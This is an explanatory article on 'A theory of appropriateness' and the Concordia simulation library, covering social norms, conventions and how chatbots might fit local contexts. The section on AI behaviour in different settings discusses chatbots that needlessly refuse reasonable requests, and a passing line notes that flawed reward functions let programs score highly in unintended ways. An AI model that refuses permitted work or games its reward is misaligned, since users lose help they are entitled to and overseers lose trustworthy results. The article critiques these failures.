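# Sasha Vezhnevets and "A theory of appropriateness" for generative AI

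## The paper and the model of a person it takes from Concordia

The theory of appropriateness describes how people come to treat some behaviour as fitting in a given setting and other behaviour as out of place, and what this means for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write and converse. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) set it out over more than 100 pages in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They define appropriateness as a guide to conduct, dress and speech that prescribes some behaviour and rules out other behaviour. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be wrong from a customer-service representative. People adjust in this way all day as they move between friends, family and office, mostly without thinking about it.

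"A theory of appropriateness" addresses the question "how can we live together?" It argues that a society needs ways to keep disagreements from escalating, such as a shared sense of what is appropriate, but that its members don't need to have the same goals.

Most conversational AI systems run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further, a step called post-training, to turn it into a product with a particular manner and rules. Researchers call it alignment when they try to make an AI system pursue the goals or values of its users, its makers or humanity. The authors think this is a poor way to frame the problem, and they start from people instead. "Our analysis treats humans like AIs and AIs like humans", they write, and they build a model of a human being around an LLM long before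 they give any advice about machines.

Leibo and colleagues released the paper on 26 December 2024. Joel Leibo is the first author and Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets the second. Eleven of the fourteen authors worked at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The others came from Mila (an AI institute in Quebec), the University of Toronto and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The paper does not state who wrote which part. Its acknowledgements credit Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who is not an author, with a critical role in most of the ideas.

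Vezhnevets's own contribution to the theory of appropriateness is easiest to trace in its model of a person. He is a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. A talk announcement, *Concordia, a multi-actor generative agent based modelling system* (Vezhnevets, 2025), lists his work on computer vision, two branches of reinforcement learning, and then simulations with LLM-driven characters. He had spent years working with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by making the actions that earned more numerical reward more likely next time. In 2023 he was lead author of the paper that introduced Concordia, a library for simulations with LLM-driven characters. The theory of appropriateness, which explains human behaviour without reward, takes its decision procedure from Concordia, along with the two assumptions behind its case against reward.

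### Actors and a game master

Social scientists have long used agent-based models, simulations in which many simple software agents follow rules or maximise some quantity while the researcher observes what their interactions produce. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) replaced the rules with an LLM. They released Concordia, an open-source library for simulating groups of characters who speak and act in plain English. Their examples include a dispute over damaged property and a small-town election in which one character runs a smear campaign against a candidate.

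The design comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where players announce what their characters attempt and a game master narrates the result. A Concordia character's move might read "Alex makes breakfast". The game master, which also runs on an LLM, decides what happens as a result, resolves conflicts between characters and tells each one what they can perceive. If a researcher wants to track money in a simulated economy, the game master also records every balance and can block a purchase that a character cannot afford.

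What a character attempts depends on its answers to three questions: what sort of situation it is in, what sort of person it is, and how someone like that would act in such a situation. Vezhnevets and his co-authors took these questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who called this the logic of appropriateness. March and Olsen held that people generally act as though they had answered the questions, whether or not they consciously ask them.

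In 2023, it was a hypothesis that an LLM could answer these questions realistically on a character's behalf. Vezhnevets and colleagues reasoned that LLMs have absorbed so much human culture that they should give plausible answers once they have the character's history. They acknowledged that an LLM may instead reproduce a stereotype of a group rather than the way its members live. They also noted that LLMs are trained on many papers about famous experiments, so if a researcher has one play the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, the result may reflect those papers more than anything resembling a human choice.

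Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, describe a second version of the library, modelled on commercial game engines such as Unity. Every character is now an "entity", a named container whose behaviour comes entirely from the components that a user puts into it. One component might store memories and another might work out what kind of person the character is. Exactly one component picks the action, and the rest supply context. The game master, which already had components in 2023, is now also an entity, so a user can refit it as a strict examiner or a storyteller. Engineers write the components, and designers can assemble them without writing new ones. The library is meant to serve people who want to benchmark AI systems, create good stories or build a working model of a society. Vezhnevets and colleagues also explain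 why they use "actor" instead of "agent", a change already made in the 2024 paper. They expect "agent" to end up as the name of a kind of tech product.

The redesign lets a researcher replace the component that picks the action and leave everything else in place. That makes it much easier to compare the three questions with a rival way of deciding.

### How an actor decides

In the 2024 paper, an actor is anyone, human or machine, who observes, remembers and acts. The actor's observations and actions are all strings of text. Leibo and colleagues do not consider this much of a restriction, because language can describe any situation, as stage directions do in a play.

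The actor contains an LLM, a memory of unlimited size and a "global workspace". That name comes from theories of consciousness in which the brain makes information from many specialised systems available at once in a common arena. In the actor, the workspace gathers the information relevant to the current decision.

1. An observation arrives and starts a fresh workspace. Nothing carries over from the previous moment except by way of memory. (In the 2023 version, components kept their contents from one step to the next.)
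2. The actor turns what is in the workspace into a query, such as "Alice in Rome in 2024". The stored memory that most resembles the query enters the workspace.
3. The actor puts summary questions to the LLM, for instance how Alice is feeling, or the first two of March and Olsen's questions. Each answer joins the workspace and influences the answers after it. Retrieval and summary questions can alternate for as long as the modeller likes.
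4. The actor asks the LLM what Alice does next. The continuation is the action.
5. The contents of the workspace, including the action, go into memory, where later queries can find them.

The fourth step is the heart of the model, which the authors call predictive pattern completion. Without its time indices, their formula for it is

a ~ p(· | φ(z))

Here *a* is the action and *z* is everything in the workspace. The framing function φ (phi) arranges the contents of the workspace as a prompt and adds the closing question. The LLM, *p*, assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, and the dot stands for those continuations. The vertical bar means "given", and the tilde means that *a* is drawn at random according to these probabilities. The LLM generates *a* one symbol at a time, adding each symbol to the context for the next.

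Memory does not appear in the formula, so a fact that the actor has stored but failed to retrieve does not influence the choice, however relevant it may be. But information that the actor retrieves often enough can slowly become part of the weights of the network *p*. "A theory of appropriateness" calls this consolidation. Someone who has heard many times that Paris is the capital of France can say so without recalling any particular occasion. In the same way, a person beside a fire does not normally retrieve the fact that fire burns, because *p* never generates the option of putting a hand in it.

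"A theory of appropriateness" gives the example of Alice at a table. Her workspace holds two sentences, that she is hungry and that she likes to eat apples. She sees an apple and a banana in front of her. The framing function joins these sentences and adds a question about what Alice should do next, and a likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple. This continuation is a prediction about a character named Alice, but it also serves as her decision because the actor playing her produced it.

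Now suppose Alice has a memory that her friend Bob asked her a few minutes ago to save the apple for him. If retrieval brings that memory into the workspace, the most likely continuation may change to Alice eating the banana. A memory that it is forbidden to eat apples would also make the banana more likely, but Bob's request concerns only this situation, while the ban could influence Alice whenever apples come up again. In both cases, her liking for apples stays in the workspace. All the sentences go into the prompt together and *p* continues it, without the model assigning a value to the pleasure of the apple and subtracting another for annoying Bob.

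The wording of the closing question matters more than the example suggests. Leibo and colleagues have the LLM complete a question about what Alice *will* do in one passage, and about what she *should* do in the next. People often do what they should not, so an LLM might well answer the two questions differently for a hungry woman alone with a forbidden apple. In 2023, Vezhnevets and colleagues warned that LLMs are often sensitive to exact wording and recommended trying many phrasings as a check.

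The 2024 paper contains no such check, because it reports no simulation or experiment. The continuations in the apple example are the ones its authors expect, and its two figures are diagrams of the workspace. For evidence about people, they rely on other researchers' findings. One is that people can begin a sentence without knowing how it will end, much as an LLM does. Another comes from patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected to treat epilepsy. An experimenter can show the right hemisphere a reason to do something, and the left hand starts doing it. When asked why, the patient answers from the left hemisphere, which handles language but has seen something different, and confidently makes up a reason that fits what that hemisphere saw. We would expect this if the brain completes patterns, but also on any theory in which people invent their reasons afterwards, so it is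 weak evidence about how they choose actions. Stronger evidence would come from the test that the 2023 paper ranked highest, comparing the model's predictions with what real people do in situations that could not have influenced the model.

### Choosing without a reward

Economists usually explain choices by utility, and reinforcement-learning researchers explain them by reward. Both are a single number that measures how good an outcome is for the chooser, who acts to maximize it. Leibo and colleagues do not use such a number, though they do not deny that incentives work. In their model, goals are verbal and come with the role. An actor who has just answered "what kind of person am I?" in a way that brings work to mind may then complete the pattern with "make money". In another setting, that goal may never come up.

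"A theory of appropriateness" first argues that pattern completion can do whatever reward maximisation can. The workspace could contain a statement that the goal of a game is to maximise some quantity *r*, a description of the current state of play, and a question about what the player does next. If the pattern-completion model *p* is powerful enough, it will produce the move most likely to maximise *r*, perhaps after writing out some steps of reasoning. The pattern-completion theory can therefore make any prediction that a reward theory makes.

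"A theory of appropriateness" then claims that its theory is the simpler one. It argues that both kinds of theory need a network that supplies common sense, but only the reward theory also needs a reward function. Reward functions are notoriously hard to write. A small mistake in one can lead a program to score highly in ways that nobody wanted, and a function that suits one study seldom suits the next. The paper compares them to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to keep their model of the heavens in line with observation.

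Their more interesting argument is about tastes. A reward theory derives a person's behaviour from what they want, which leaves open why they want it. In the pattern-completion theory, wants can follow from behaviour. Someone who searches memory for an answer to "what kind of person am I?", and finds many happy hours of sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music and few of electronic dance music, will conclude that they are a folk-music person and choose accordingly. "A theory of appropriateness" quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who held that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. Chilli peppers are another example. Their active ingredient triggers pain receptors and keeps most other mammals away, yet people who grow up with spicy food often prefer it. Reward theorists can handle such cases, for example by having slow evolution set the rewards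 that guide fast learning. The paper grants that these repairs work as far as they go, but its authors suspect they are more epicycles.

A theory that can imitate any maximiser, and any failed maximiser too, rules out very little, which limits what the first argument establishes. The theory can attribute a player's best move to *p* being strong enough, and a worse move to *p* being too weak or the reasoning going astray. "A theory of appropriateness" concedes much of this. It describes both approaches as "general enough to account for all the facts", so it does not look for an observation that would refute the reward theories. Following the philosopher Richard Rorty, it treats usefulness as the only test of a theory and makes no claim to describe how humans "really are". That position is consistent, but it means the theory has to be judged entirely by what researchers can do with the model.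 Once a researcher settles on a particular LLM, a set of questions and a store of memories, the model does make definite predictions, which can turn out wrong.

The claim to simplicity is harder to defend. A reward function may take up one line, while an LLM has billions of adjustable numbers and needs an enormous body of text to set them. The authors reply that reward theories need such a network anyway. This is fair for behavior at a dinner party, where any useful model has to include language and custom, but much less fair for someone learning which of two levers pays out more often, a task that psychologists model with a reward and two or three free parameters. The authors call practical knowledge of how to get food and survive "home territory" for reward theories, though they believe theirs can cover it too.

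The argument about tastes has a further difficulty. "A theory of appropriateness" assumes that *p* arrives already trained on a massive body of text, and that its choices "reflect reasonably sensible and stable preferences". Those preferences come from the text, which is full of people liking and disliking things. The theory can explain why Alice's tastes differ from Bob's, since the two have different memories, but it explains much less about why the network has any leanings at all. Nor does the theory remove optimisation. An LLM learns by reducing a numerical prediction error, and the paper suggests that an actor's network could go on learning from the gap between what it predicted and what happened. A prediction error is not a reward, so the paper's claim stands as worded, but a modeller who adopts the theory still has an error to minimise.

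Many would say the best reason to keep reward comes from neuroscience. Dopamine cells in the brain appear to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and many reinforcement-learning methods use the same quantity. Leibo and colleagues admit that their theory does not immediately suggest a role for dopamine, but they answer that it suggests other links to the brain. If an actor misses the best move because of a weak *p*, that looks like a failure of stored knowledge. If the cause is a faulty chain of reasoning, it looks like a failure of planning. They call these readings "every bit as interesting as the dopamine interpretation". That may be true, but the readings don't explain the dopamine recordings, and a theory that aims to cover the same facts as its rival with fewer parts should explain them.

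Later in the paper, the authors cite brain-imaging studies that make the omission more awkward. In one, a region that they describe as part of the brain's reward circuitry became active when people punished unfair behaviour. In another, a neighbouring region tracked social approval much as it tracks other rewards. The authors explain norms mostly through approval and disapproval, and they anticipate the objection that these are just forms of reward. They reply that one could certainly translate approval into reward, but that this would give a complicated answer to a simple question.

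## How conventions, approval and disapproval make behaviour appropriate

Approval and disapproval matter so much in the theory because of what it has to explain. Leibo and colleagues start from five facts about appropriate behaviour:

1. It depends on context, which includes the situation, the people in it and their culture. A woman may make fun of her own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily has overstepped.
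2. It is arbitrary, because a society could have settled on something else.
3. It is usually automatic. People lower their voices indoors without deciding to.
4. It can change fast, as when mask-wearing took hold during the COVID-19 pandemic, though some norms last for decades.
5. People back it with sanctions, which range from a word of criticism to the loss of a job.

"A theory of appropriateness" calls a convention arbitrary if a different behaviour would become the appropriate one once everyone switched to it at the same time. People can still care strongly about an arbitrary convention. Religious dissenters once accepted persecution in a dispute over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. Some arbitrary conventions can also be better than others. A society might get more done if its manners did not require long conversations about trivial matters, but the custom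 would still be arbitrary. The paper allows that some norms, perhaps those that limit harm within a group, are not arbitrary.

### Conventions and the weight of precedent

Leibo and colleagues start from conventions to explain norms. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, they define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Reproducing a pattern means deriving it from a source, so that a different source would have led to different behaviour. The result need not look like its source. For example, a bolt does not resemble a nut, but manufacturers cut its thread to fit the nuts already in use. Behaviour that people copy because it works better than the alternatives is not a convention.

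To make this exact, the authors imagine editing an actor's memories. Say Alice greets people with "hello". Go through everything she remembers and, wherever she or anyone else says "hello" or something with nearly the same meaning, put "duck duck duck" instead. Alice is sensitive to convention if both of these are now true:

p(a | z(o, m′)) < p(a | z(o, m))

p(a | z(o, m′)) < p(a′ | z(o, m′))

Here *o* is what she observes (someone arriving), *a* is "hello" and *a′* is "duck duck duck". Her original memory is *m*, the edited one is *m′*, and *z* is the resulting workspace. The top line means she has become less likely to say "hello", and the bottom line means she is now more likely to say "duck duck duck" than "hello". A stricter version changes only a fraction of the memories and requires the new greeting to become more likely as that fraction grows. Two expressions have "nearly the same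 meaning" if swapping one for the other leaves the LLM's predictions of what comes next almost unchanged.

The test might miss the conventions an actor knows best. According to the theory, a custom that someone repeats often enough moves from memory into the network's weights, which the edit does not change. Few adults, for example, need to recall an earlier "hello" to say it. The test would also classify many skills as conventions. If Alice learned to soak beans by watching her mother, replacing those memories would probably change how she soaks them, even if her mother's method is the best one. Only the verbal definition excludes skills, through the phrase "because of the weight of precedent".

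A convention's scope is the set of people who reproduce it. This may be two friends, a family that always washes its hands on coming home, or a whole society, in which case "A theory of appropriateness" calls the scope generic. The paper calculates the probability that a group carries out a joint pattern by multiplying the probabilities that each member plays their part. If each person does so with probability 0.99, ten people succeed together about 90% of the time and a hundred only about 37%. For a hundred people to reach 90%, each would have to be reliable about 99.9% of the time.

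The authors answer that many different actions can count as playing one's part, which makes each person more likely to do so. Their formula still treats the whole as failing if one person slips. That suits their example of the London Underground, where one person who steps onto the tracks can stop everyone, but it doesn't suit a queue, which can carry on after one person pushes in.

One person can disrupt a convention but cannot replace it, because the thousands of precedents set by everyone else outweigh the few they can add. Others have reason to follow only after enough people have switched together.

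### Sanctions and norms

A convention alone does not stop people from doing what they would like to do, so the theory also needs sanctions, which are utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. The formal definition again works by editing memory, in this case by adding another person's response to Alice's memory of someone doing something. The response is a negative sanction for Alice if adding it makes her less likely to do the same thing, and a positive one if it makes her more likely to.

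A sanction can teach bystanders what is appropriate even if its target never notices it. Someone who tells friends that the president behaved appallingly will probably not influence the president, but the friends learn something about how a president should behave. They can pass it on as gossip to people who saw neither the act nor the reaction. Leibo and colleagues think most sanctioning is of this kind, and that it often isn't meant to teach anyone. People also condemn others to show which group they belong to, and bystanders still learn from it.

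A norm is a standard of behaviour that a conventional, society-wide pattern of sanctioning encourages. The sanctioning has to be conventional, but the behaviour need not be. Driving on the correct side of the road is both a convention and a norm. Matching bolts to nuts is a convention but not a norm, because manufacturers do it to make the parts fit, not to win approval. Skilful woodworking can be a norm without being a convention. People praise it, but a carpenter makes a joint in a certain way because it holds.

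Friends and families have their own sanctions, which depend on the history between particular people. Whose turn it is to buy drinks depends on who bought the last round, and friends can exchange insults that would offend a stranger. A single betrayal can change what is appropriate between two friends, whereas nobody can change a norm alone.

"A theory of appropriateness" defines norms by sanctions and lets convention decide what counts as a sanction. It gives the example of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada and missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to give stronger and stronger ones. The definitions do not presuppose one another, though they may look circular. A convention needs only precedent, and a sanction needs only an effect on what an actor is likely to do, so neither requires norms to exist already.

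The formal definition of a sanction is too broad. Suppose Alice remembers that Bob lit a fire and Carol coughed. If this makes Alice less likely to light a fire, the cough counts as a sanction, even if Carol didn't disapprove of anything. The words "social disapproval" exclude the cough, but nothing in the formula corresponds to them. The fifth fact also follows automatically from the definition, as the authors acknowledge, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction of the theory.

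### How a rule becomes a habit

Everyone may drive at 75 miles per hour on a road where the posted limit is 65. The limit is an explicit norm, which people can state in shared wording, like a law or proverb. Leibo and colleagues treat the expectation of 75 as an implicit norm, which people recognise but have no standard wording for. Both can influence the same driver, who may keep to 65 one day when she thinks of herself as law-abiding and drive at 75 the next because she is late or somebody honks.

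Conversational distance is a better example than driving speed of a norm that is hard to put into words, since any driver could say "people do 75 here". Japanese people sit farther apart when they talk than Venezuelans do, with Americans in between. People in each country can tell when someone is too close, but when asked for the right distance, they give different answers or show it with their hands.

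In the model, an explicit norm is a sentence that the actor must recall from memory, as someone learning a card game must recall the rules at every turn. With enough repetition, consolidation turns it into an implicit norm, and the actor behaves appropriately without recalling it. In the same way, people may at first obey a new law only where someone could catch them, and years later obey it even when alone.

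"A theory of appropriateness" predicts that when an explicit norm conflicts with an implicit one and nobody is watching, people will follow the implicit one. Its example is people who condemn a family for eating its dead pet dog, and who still do so after running out of reasons and laughing in embarrassment. This would explain why arguments so rarely change how people live. In public, the threat of legal punishment can lead people to follow the explicit norm instead.

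### Do norms last, and do newcomers adopt them?

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations with established norms will tend to maintain them and that new actors who join will adopt them. Each sanction discourages the behaviour it targets and adds a precedent for sanctioning that behaviour again. A newcomer learns both to avoid the behaviour and to sanction it, provided she can recognise a sanction and her network is similar enough to everyone else's.

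The best-known evidence on when established behaviour gives way comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), in which Centola, Becker and colleagues had volunteers settle on a convention and then brought in a minority committed to another. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes 10 groups of 20 participants, who had a financial incentive to agree on a linguistic norm. Minorities that reached a critical size of around 25% of the group, or five people in a group of 20, consistently overturned the established convention.

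This fits the idea that precedent holds a convention in place until enough people defect together, but reward could also explain it. The participants earned money by agreeing, so someone who cared only about the money would also have switched once enough others had. The 25% figure is not a constant. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports simulations of 1,000 people in which a committed minority below 19% never started a change within 50,000 time steps. Between 19% and 25%, the delay depended heavily on how many of the others were "explorers".

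Conventions among LLMs grow from the agents' existing leanings as well as from precedent. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found that groups of LLM agents amplify the leanings of individual agents. They therefore tested committed minorities separately against a "strong" convention, which the agents favoured, and a "weak" one.

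Evidence that newcomers adopt norms is thinner. For this conjecture, Leibo and colleagues later cite *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), which reproduced a human experiment in which people punish wrongdoers to show that they are trustworthy. The LLM agents did this only when they had both individual personas and the ability to reason about other minds. This fits poorly with the 2024 paper's claim that following norms need not involve sophisticated reasoning about other minds, though punishing as a signal may be a special case. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) describes norms that spread through conversation until conflicts almost vanished. However, the designers gave each agent its own database of norms, which supplied much of what a theory of norms should explain.

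### A simulated market for status

*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), which Vezhnevets and Leibo co-authored, describes the most elaborate simulation based on the theory. It tested whether seeing and discussing other people's possessions makes status goods more attractive. The researchers used Concordia to create 50 characters from Los Angeles, some poor and some rich, who asked themselves March and Olsen's three questions before acting.

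The simulation ran for five days. Each day, the characters traded food, gadgets, clothing and accessories in five rounds, then lived through a few everyday events and went on a first date with someone new. On the date, each character saw one thing their partner was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, and the two talked for 80 turns. In the comparison runs, the characters only traded.

Status goods made up about 35% of purchases and 31% of bids in the runs with dates, compared with 21% and 12% in the runs without. Prices of some luxuries rose sharply after the first dates. Demand for a collectible doll called Labubu rose by about 1.45% for each 1% increase in its price, which economists call a Veblen effect. Demand for food, gadgets and most clothing fell as prices rose.

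Cross and colleagues then froze all prices at their starting level to test whether rising prices were what attracted buyers. Status goods rose to 48% of purchases, and they conclude that social contagion drives demand, not cost. The result shows that demand can grow without rising prices. But a designer handbag is still expensive at its starting price, so freezing prices does not remove cost as a signal of wealth. It also keeps the bag affordable for more buyers.

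In another check, they replaced the real brands with invented ones, and the gap persisted at 29% against 18%. The fame of Chanel or Rolex therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, the invented goods kept similar prices and descriptions, and a name like "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" still sounds expensive.

The main result could also have a simpler explanation. Characters who go on a first date every evening have a reason to buy good clothes whatever their partners wear, and an LLM's training data surely includes text about people dressing up for dates. Runs in which characters go on dates but never see or hear about anyone's possessions would separate the two explanations, but Cross and colleagues report none.

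A later experiment avoids this problem because everyone in it went on dates. After the fifth day, the researchers added "influencers" who criticised mainstream luxuries and praised either hipster goods or streetwear. Demand for hipster goods jumped when the influencers praised them and stayed flat when they praised streetwear, so what the characters heard clearly affected demand. Disapproval had much less effect. The Chanel handbag kept a high price in both versions, which the researchers attributed to the influence of older memories. That fits the conjecture that established patterns persist, though five more days is a short time for a fashion to fade.

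Both precedent and the LLM's training influenced the characters' choices. When the researchers had characters choose a colour for a social media banner, those from Kerala in India picked green more than 70% of the time. The colour was arbitrary, but the LLM favoured green before any of the characters had met, and dates strengthened the preference. Every character ran on the same LLM, Google's Gemma 3, and the researchers leave forecasts of new human behaviour to future work.

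### Appropriate and good

Under these definitions, a norm can be monstrous. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of slavery, which societies once considered appropriate and now find abhorrent. They also cite research showing that women volunteer more often than men for thankless tasks at work, and that coworkers ask them more often. Doing such tasks is appropriate and helps everyone, but the burden is unfairly divided.

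The theory allows for people who oppose a norm. They may belong to several groups whose norms conflict, or break a norm openly to weaken it, as Rosa Parks did. The theory also leaves room to ask whether a norm helps people to live together. It is much harder to say within the theory that the opponent is right, because calling something moral means asserting that the community approves of it. An abolitionist in a slave-owning society who called slavery immoral would then have been falsely claiming that her community disapproved of it.

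A defender could reply that she spoke for a smaller community, or that she was trying to change what the larger one approved of. "A theory of appropriateness" does hold that moral talk works as a sanction. But this explains only what her words could achieve, and a society's critics usually want to claim more than that. The paper leaves open whether there are moral truths that every culture must recognise to survive.

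The definition also leaves unclear whose approval counts. A pattern of sanctioning is generic if much of society reproduces it, and enslaved people were part of society. If their disapproval counts, slavery may not have been a norm where they were the majority, but if it does not, a norm is whatever those with the power to punish agree on.

### Reasoning as a norm

Leibo and colleagues extend the account to reasoning, using the term "epistemic norms" for a community's standards of argument and evidence. For a given group, one statement justifies another if the group's norms allow the inference. Forecasters praise each other for putting probabilities on their beliefs and revising them, while other communities trust scripture or intuition. Leibo and colleagues refuse to rank these standards from a neutral point of view, but they accept that some serve a particular goal better than others.

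Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) make this the centre of the theory in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They keep the 2024 definitions of convention and norm almost unchanged and leave out the advice on AI. They also drop the several rankings of preferences that an actor combined in the 2024 version to settle conflicts between its reasons. They describe the new version as "society-first" because it starts with people who already have a culture and uses that culture to explain their preferences.

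The main new claim is that rational choice is a learned practice. Economists and engineers teach people to list the options, work out the consequences and pick the option with the highest expected value, and they punish those who don't. For example, a reviewer who rejects a paper for violating the axioms of expected utility is applying a sanction. Following the historian Thomas Kuhn, the authors describe scientific revolutions in the same way, with a new school winning by founding journals and training reviewers who approve of different work. These examples stretch the 2024 definition of a norm, which required a pattern of sanctioning across much of society, because economists are only one group within a society.

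Leibo and colleagues cite the Hadza as evidence that expertise does not require rational choice. Hadza hunters provide most of the meat in their people's diet with bows they make themselves. In a study by other researchers, expert bow makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in a bow's design, and most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Leibo and colleagues find this mysterious if the makers are rational agents with an accurate model of the world. It is less mysterious if finding out for oneself takes a lot of time and effort, because copying one's elders may then be the choice with the highest expected value.

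The 2026 paper also replaces the popular division of the mind into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. It treats both as pattern completion with different numbers of steps. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the quick completion is that the ball costs 10 cents. A longer chain of thought reaches the correct answer, 5 cents. Longer chains don't always give better answers, though. In an experiment on gun control, people who were good with numbers could be worse at reading data that contradicted their politics. The authors suggest that such people use their skill to explain the data away.

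"A theory of appropriateness" calls a thought rational if it is a probable completion given the observations and the community's current norms of reasoning. The bat-and-ball problem is hard to reconcile with this definition. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Ten cents is a very probable completion for many people, yet the paper calls it incorrect. It could be said to violate the norms of arithmetic, but a ten-cent ball and a bat costing $1 more come to $1.20, whatever answer a community approves of. The paper recognises that some communities, above all scientific ones, let feedback from the physical world settle what is correct. That feedback does not depend on anyone's approval, and it is a large part of what people usually mean by getting something right.

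"A theory of appropriateness" rests its case against rational-choice theory on simplicity, even though it treats Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two theories that fit the facts, as a norm that some communities hold and others do not. An economist who prefers exact predictions to fewer assumptions can therefore reject the argument without breaking any rule that her field enforces.

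## How AI systems should behave in different settings

It is hard for a company to serve forecasters, scientists and religious communities with one chatbot if they disagree even about what makes a good argument. Leibo and colleagues think the usual solution is to make the chatbot talk like a customer-service representative everywhere. They find this understandable because the chatbot represents the company, which is responsible for what it says and so has reason to be stricter than a social network moderating its users' posts. But the resulting "lowest common denominator" style, meant to please every audience, doesn't satisfy any of them.

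"A theory of appropriateness" gives equal weight to a chatbot saying something offensive and a chatbot refusing a reasonable request. A safety filter that prevents some offensive replies but causes many needless refusals may therefore leave the chatbot no more appropriate than before.

Companies set a chatbot's manner partly by paying people to rate its answers. Leibo and colleagues compare these raters to jurors, because the company can give them a rubric and ask them to apply it regardless of their own preferences. On this view, a bland chatbot results from a product decision that its maker could change.

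### One model, two apps

Suppose a phone has two apps that run on the same LLM, one with a blue icon labelled "Tech Support" and one with a red icon labelled "Comedy Writing Assistant". Either app could help with a broken printer or write a sketch. Someone who asks the comedy app about their printer has little reason to complain if the answer contains a joke, but the same joke would be a fault in the tech-support app. The user's choice of app changes what is appropriate for the model to say, even though the model has the same abilities in both.

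Swearing is acceptable in a comedy app but not in an app for kindergarten teachers, however capable the model is. For this reason, "A theory of appropriateness" favours many specialised apps, though it accepts that a single general model could run all of them.

But the click reflects only the choice of the person who made it. A joke that suits the comedy app can still hurt someone who sees a screenshot, and "A theory of appropriateness" predicts that some people will be outraged that apps with other standards exist at all. Letting each person customise a private assistant does not solve this. The paper argues that a society can easily tolerate one odd individual and his assistant, but that getting large groups to tolerate smaller ones they find unacceptable is much harder.

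### Missing context

Users know who they are, what they want and which company made the chatbot, but the chatbot may have no information about its user, or even about whether it is addressing one person or a crowd. Leibo and colleagues see this as the central problem, because only bland language is safe with so little information. They would give the model the user's region, the kind of app it is running in, the day's news, any holidays and even the weather. They say that with modern systems this mostly means adding the information to the prompt, without retraining the model.

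Some of the most useful information is private. Automated filters often rate posts by drag queens as toxic because the posts contain insults that the community uses playfully. A filter with information about the speaker could avoid this mistake, but a model that receives people's race or gender can also learn to discriminate. "A theory of appropriateness" calls for constant monitoring for bias and recommends Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, in which information should flow only where appropriate.

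"A theory of appropriateness" later suggests that AI systems may not need private data after all. People who join a forum or open a comedy app have already sorted themselves into groups, so a bot can learn the local norms without a file on each user. The bot would need less personal data, but membership of a forum for drag queens still reveals something about a person, and whoever runs the forum has the list of members.

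Recent tests cast doubt on how much a model gains from context in its prompt. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that LLMs predicted these norms more accurately than nearly all individual people. However, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found much weaker results across countries. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each pairing an everyday behaviour, such as laughing or kissing, with a particular situation. They asked four LLMs to estimate each society's average ratings.

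In all four models' estimates, differences between societies were less than half as large as in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

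The user's region is first on the 2024 paper's list of useful context, but naming the society in these models' prompts didn't give them a reliable picture of local norms. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) suggests that models can also recognise a culture and fail to act on it. Both results strengthen the case for the other half of the 2024 paper's proposal, which is to have communities train their own versions.

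### A shared model with local versions

In this proposal, one company builds a base model and is responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Developers and communities then adapt copies of it. A developer in a religiously conservative country could make a comedy assistant that differs from one for a secular audience, and a web forum could tune a moderation bot to its own rules and history. Others with similar needs could start from these adapted versions. This would spread authority across users, communities, companies and governments, an arrangement that the political economist Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance.

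Developers can add an explicit norm, such as "No obscenity in this app," to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every user's message. Such rules are quick to change but bad at fine distinctions. Implicit norms require further training, which changes the network's weights. Training is slower and more expensive, but it can capture standards that nobody knows how to write down. Constitutional AI combines the two approaches. Developers write principles in plain language, and the model then trains on feedback from an AI that applies them.

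Commercial practice already resembles the upper levels of this scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both let businesses adapt a model through the system prompt, within limits the developer sets. Publishing these documents provides some of the transparency that Leibo and colleagues ask for, although it does not guarantee that the models behave as described. ChatGPT can also remember details from earlier conversations and follow a user's standing instructions. But these features adapt the chatbot to one person, and Leibo and colleagues care mainly about groups. Commercial products still do not usually let the members of a forum jointly train a bot by approving or disapproving of what it writes.

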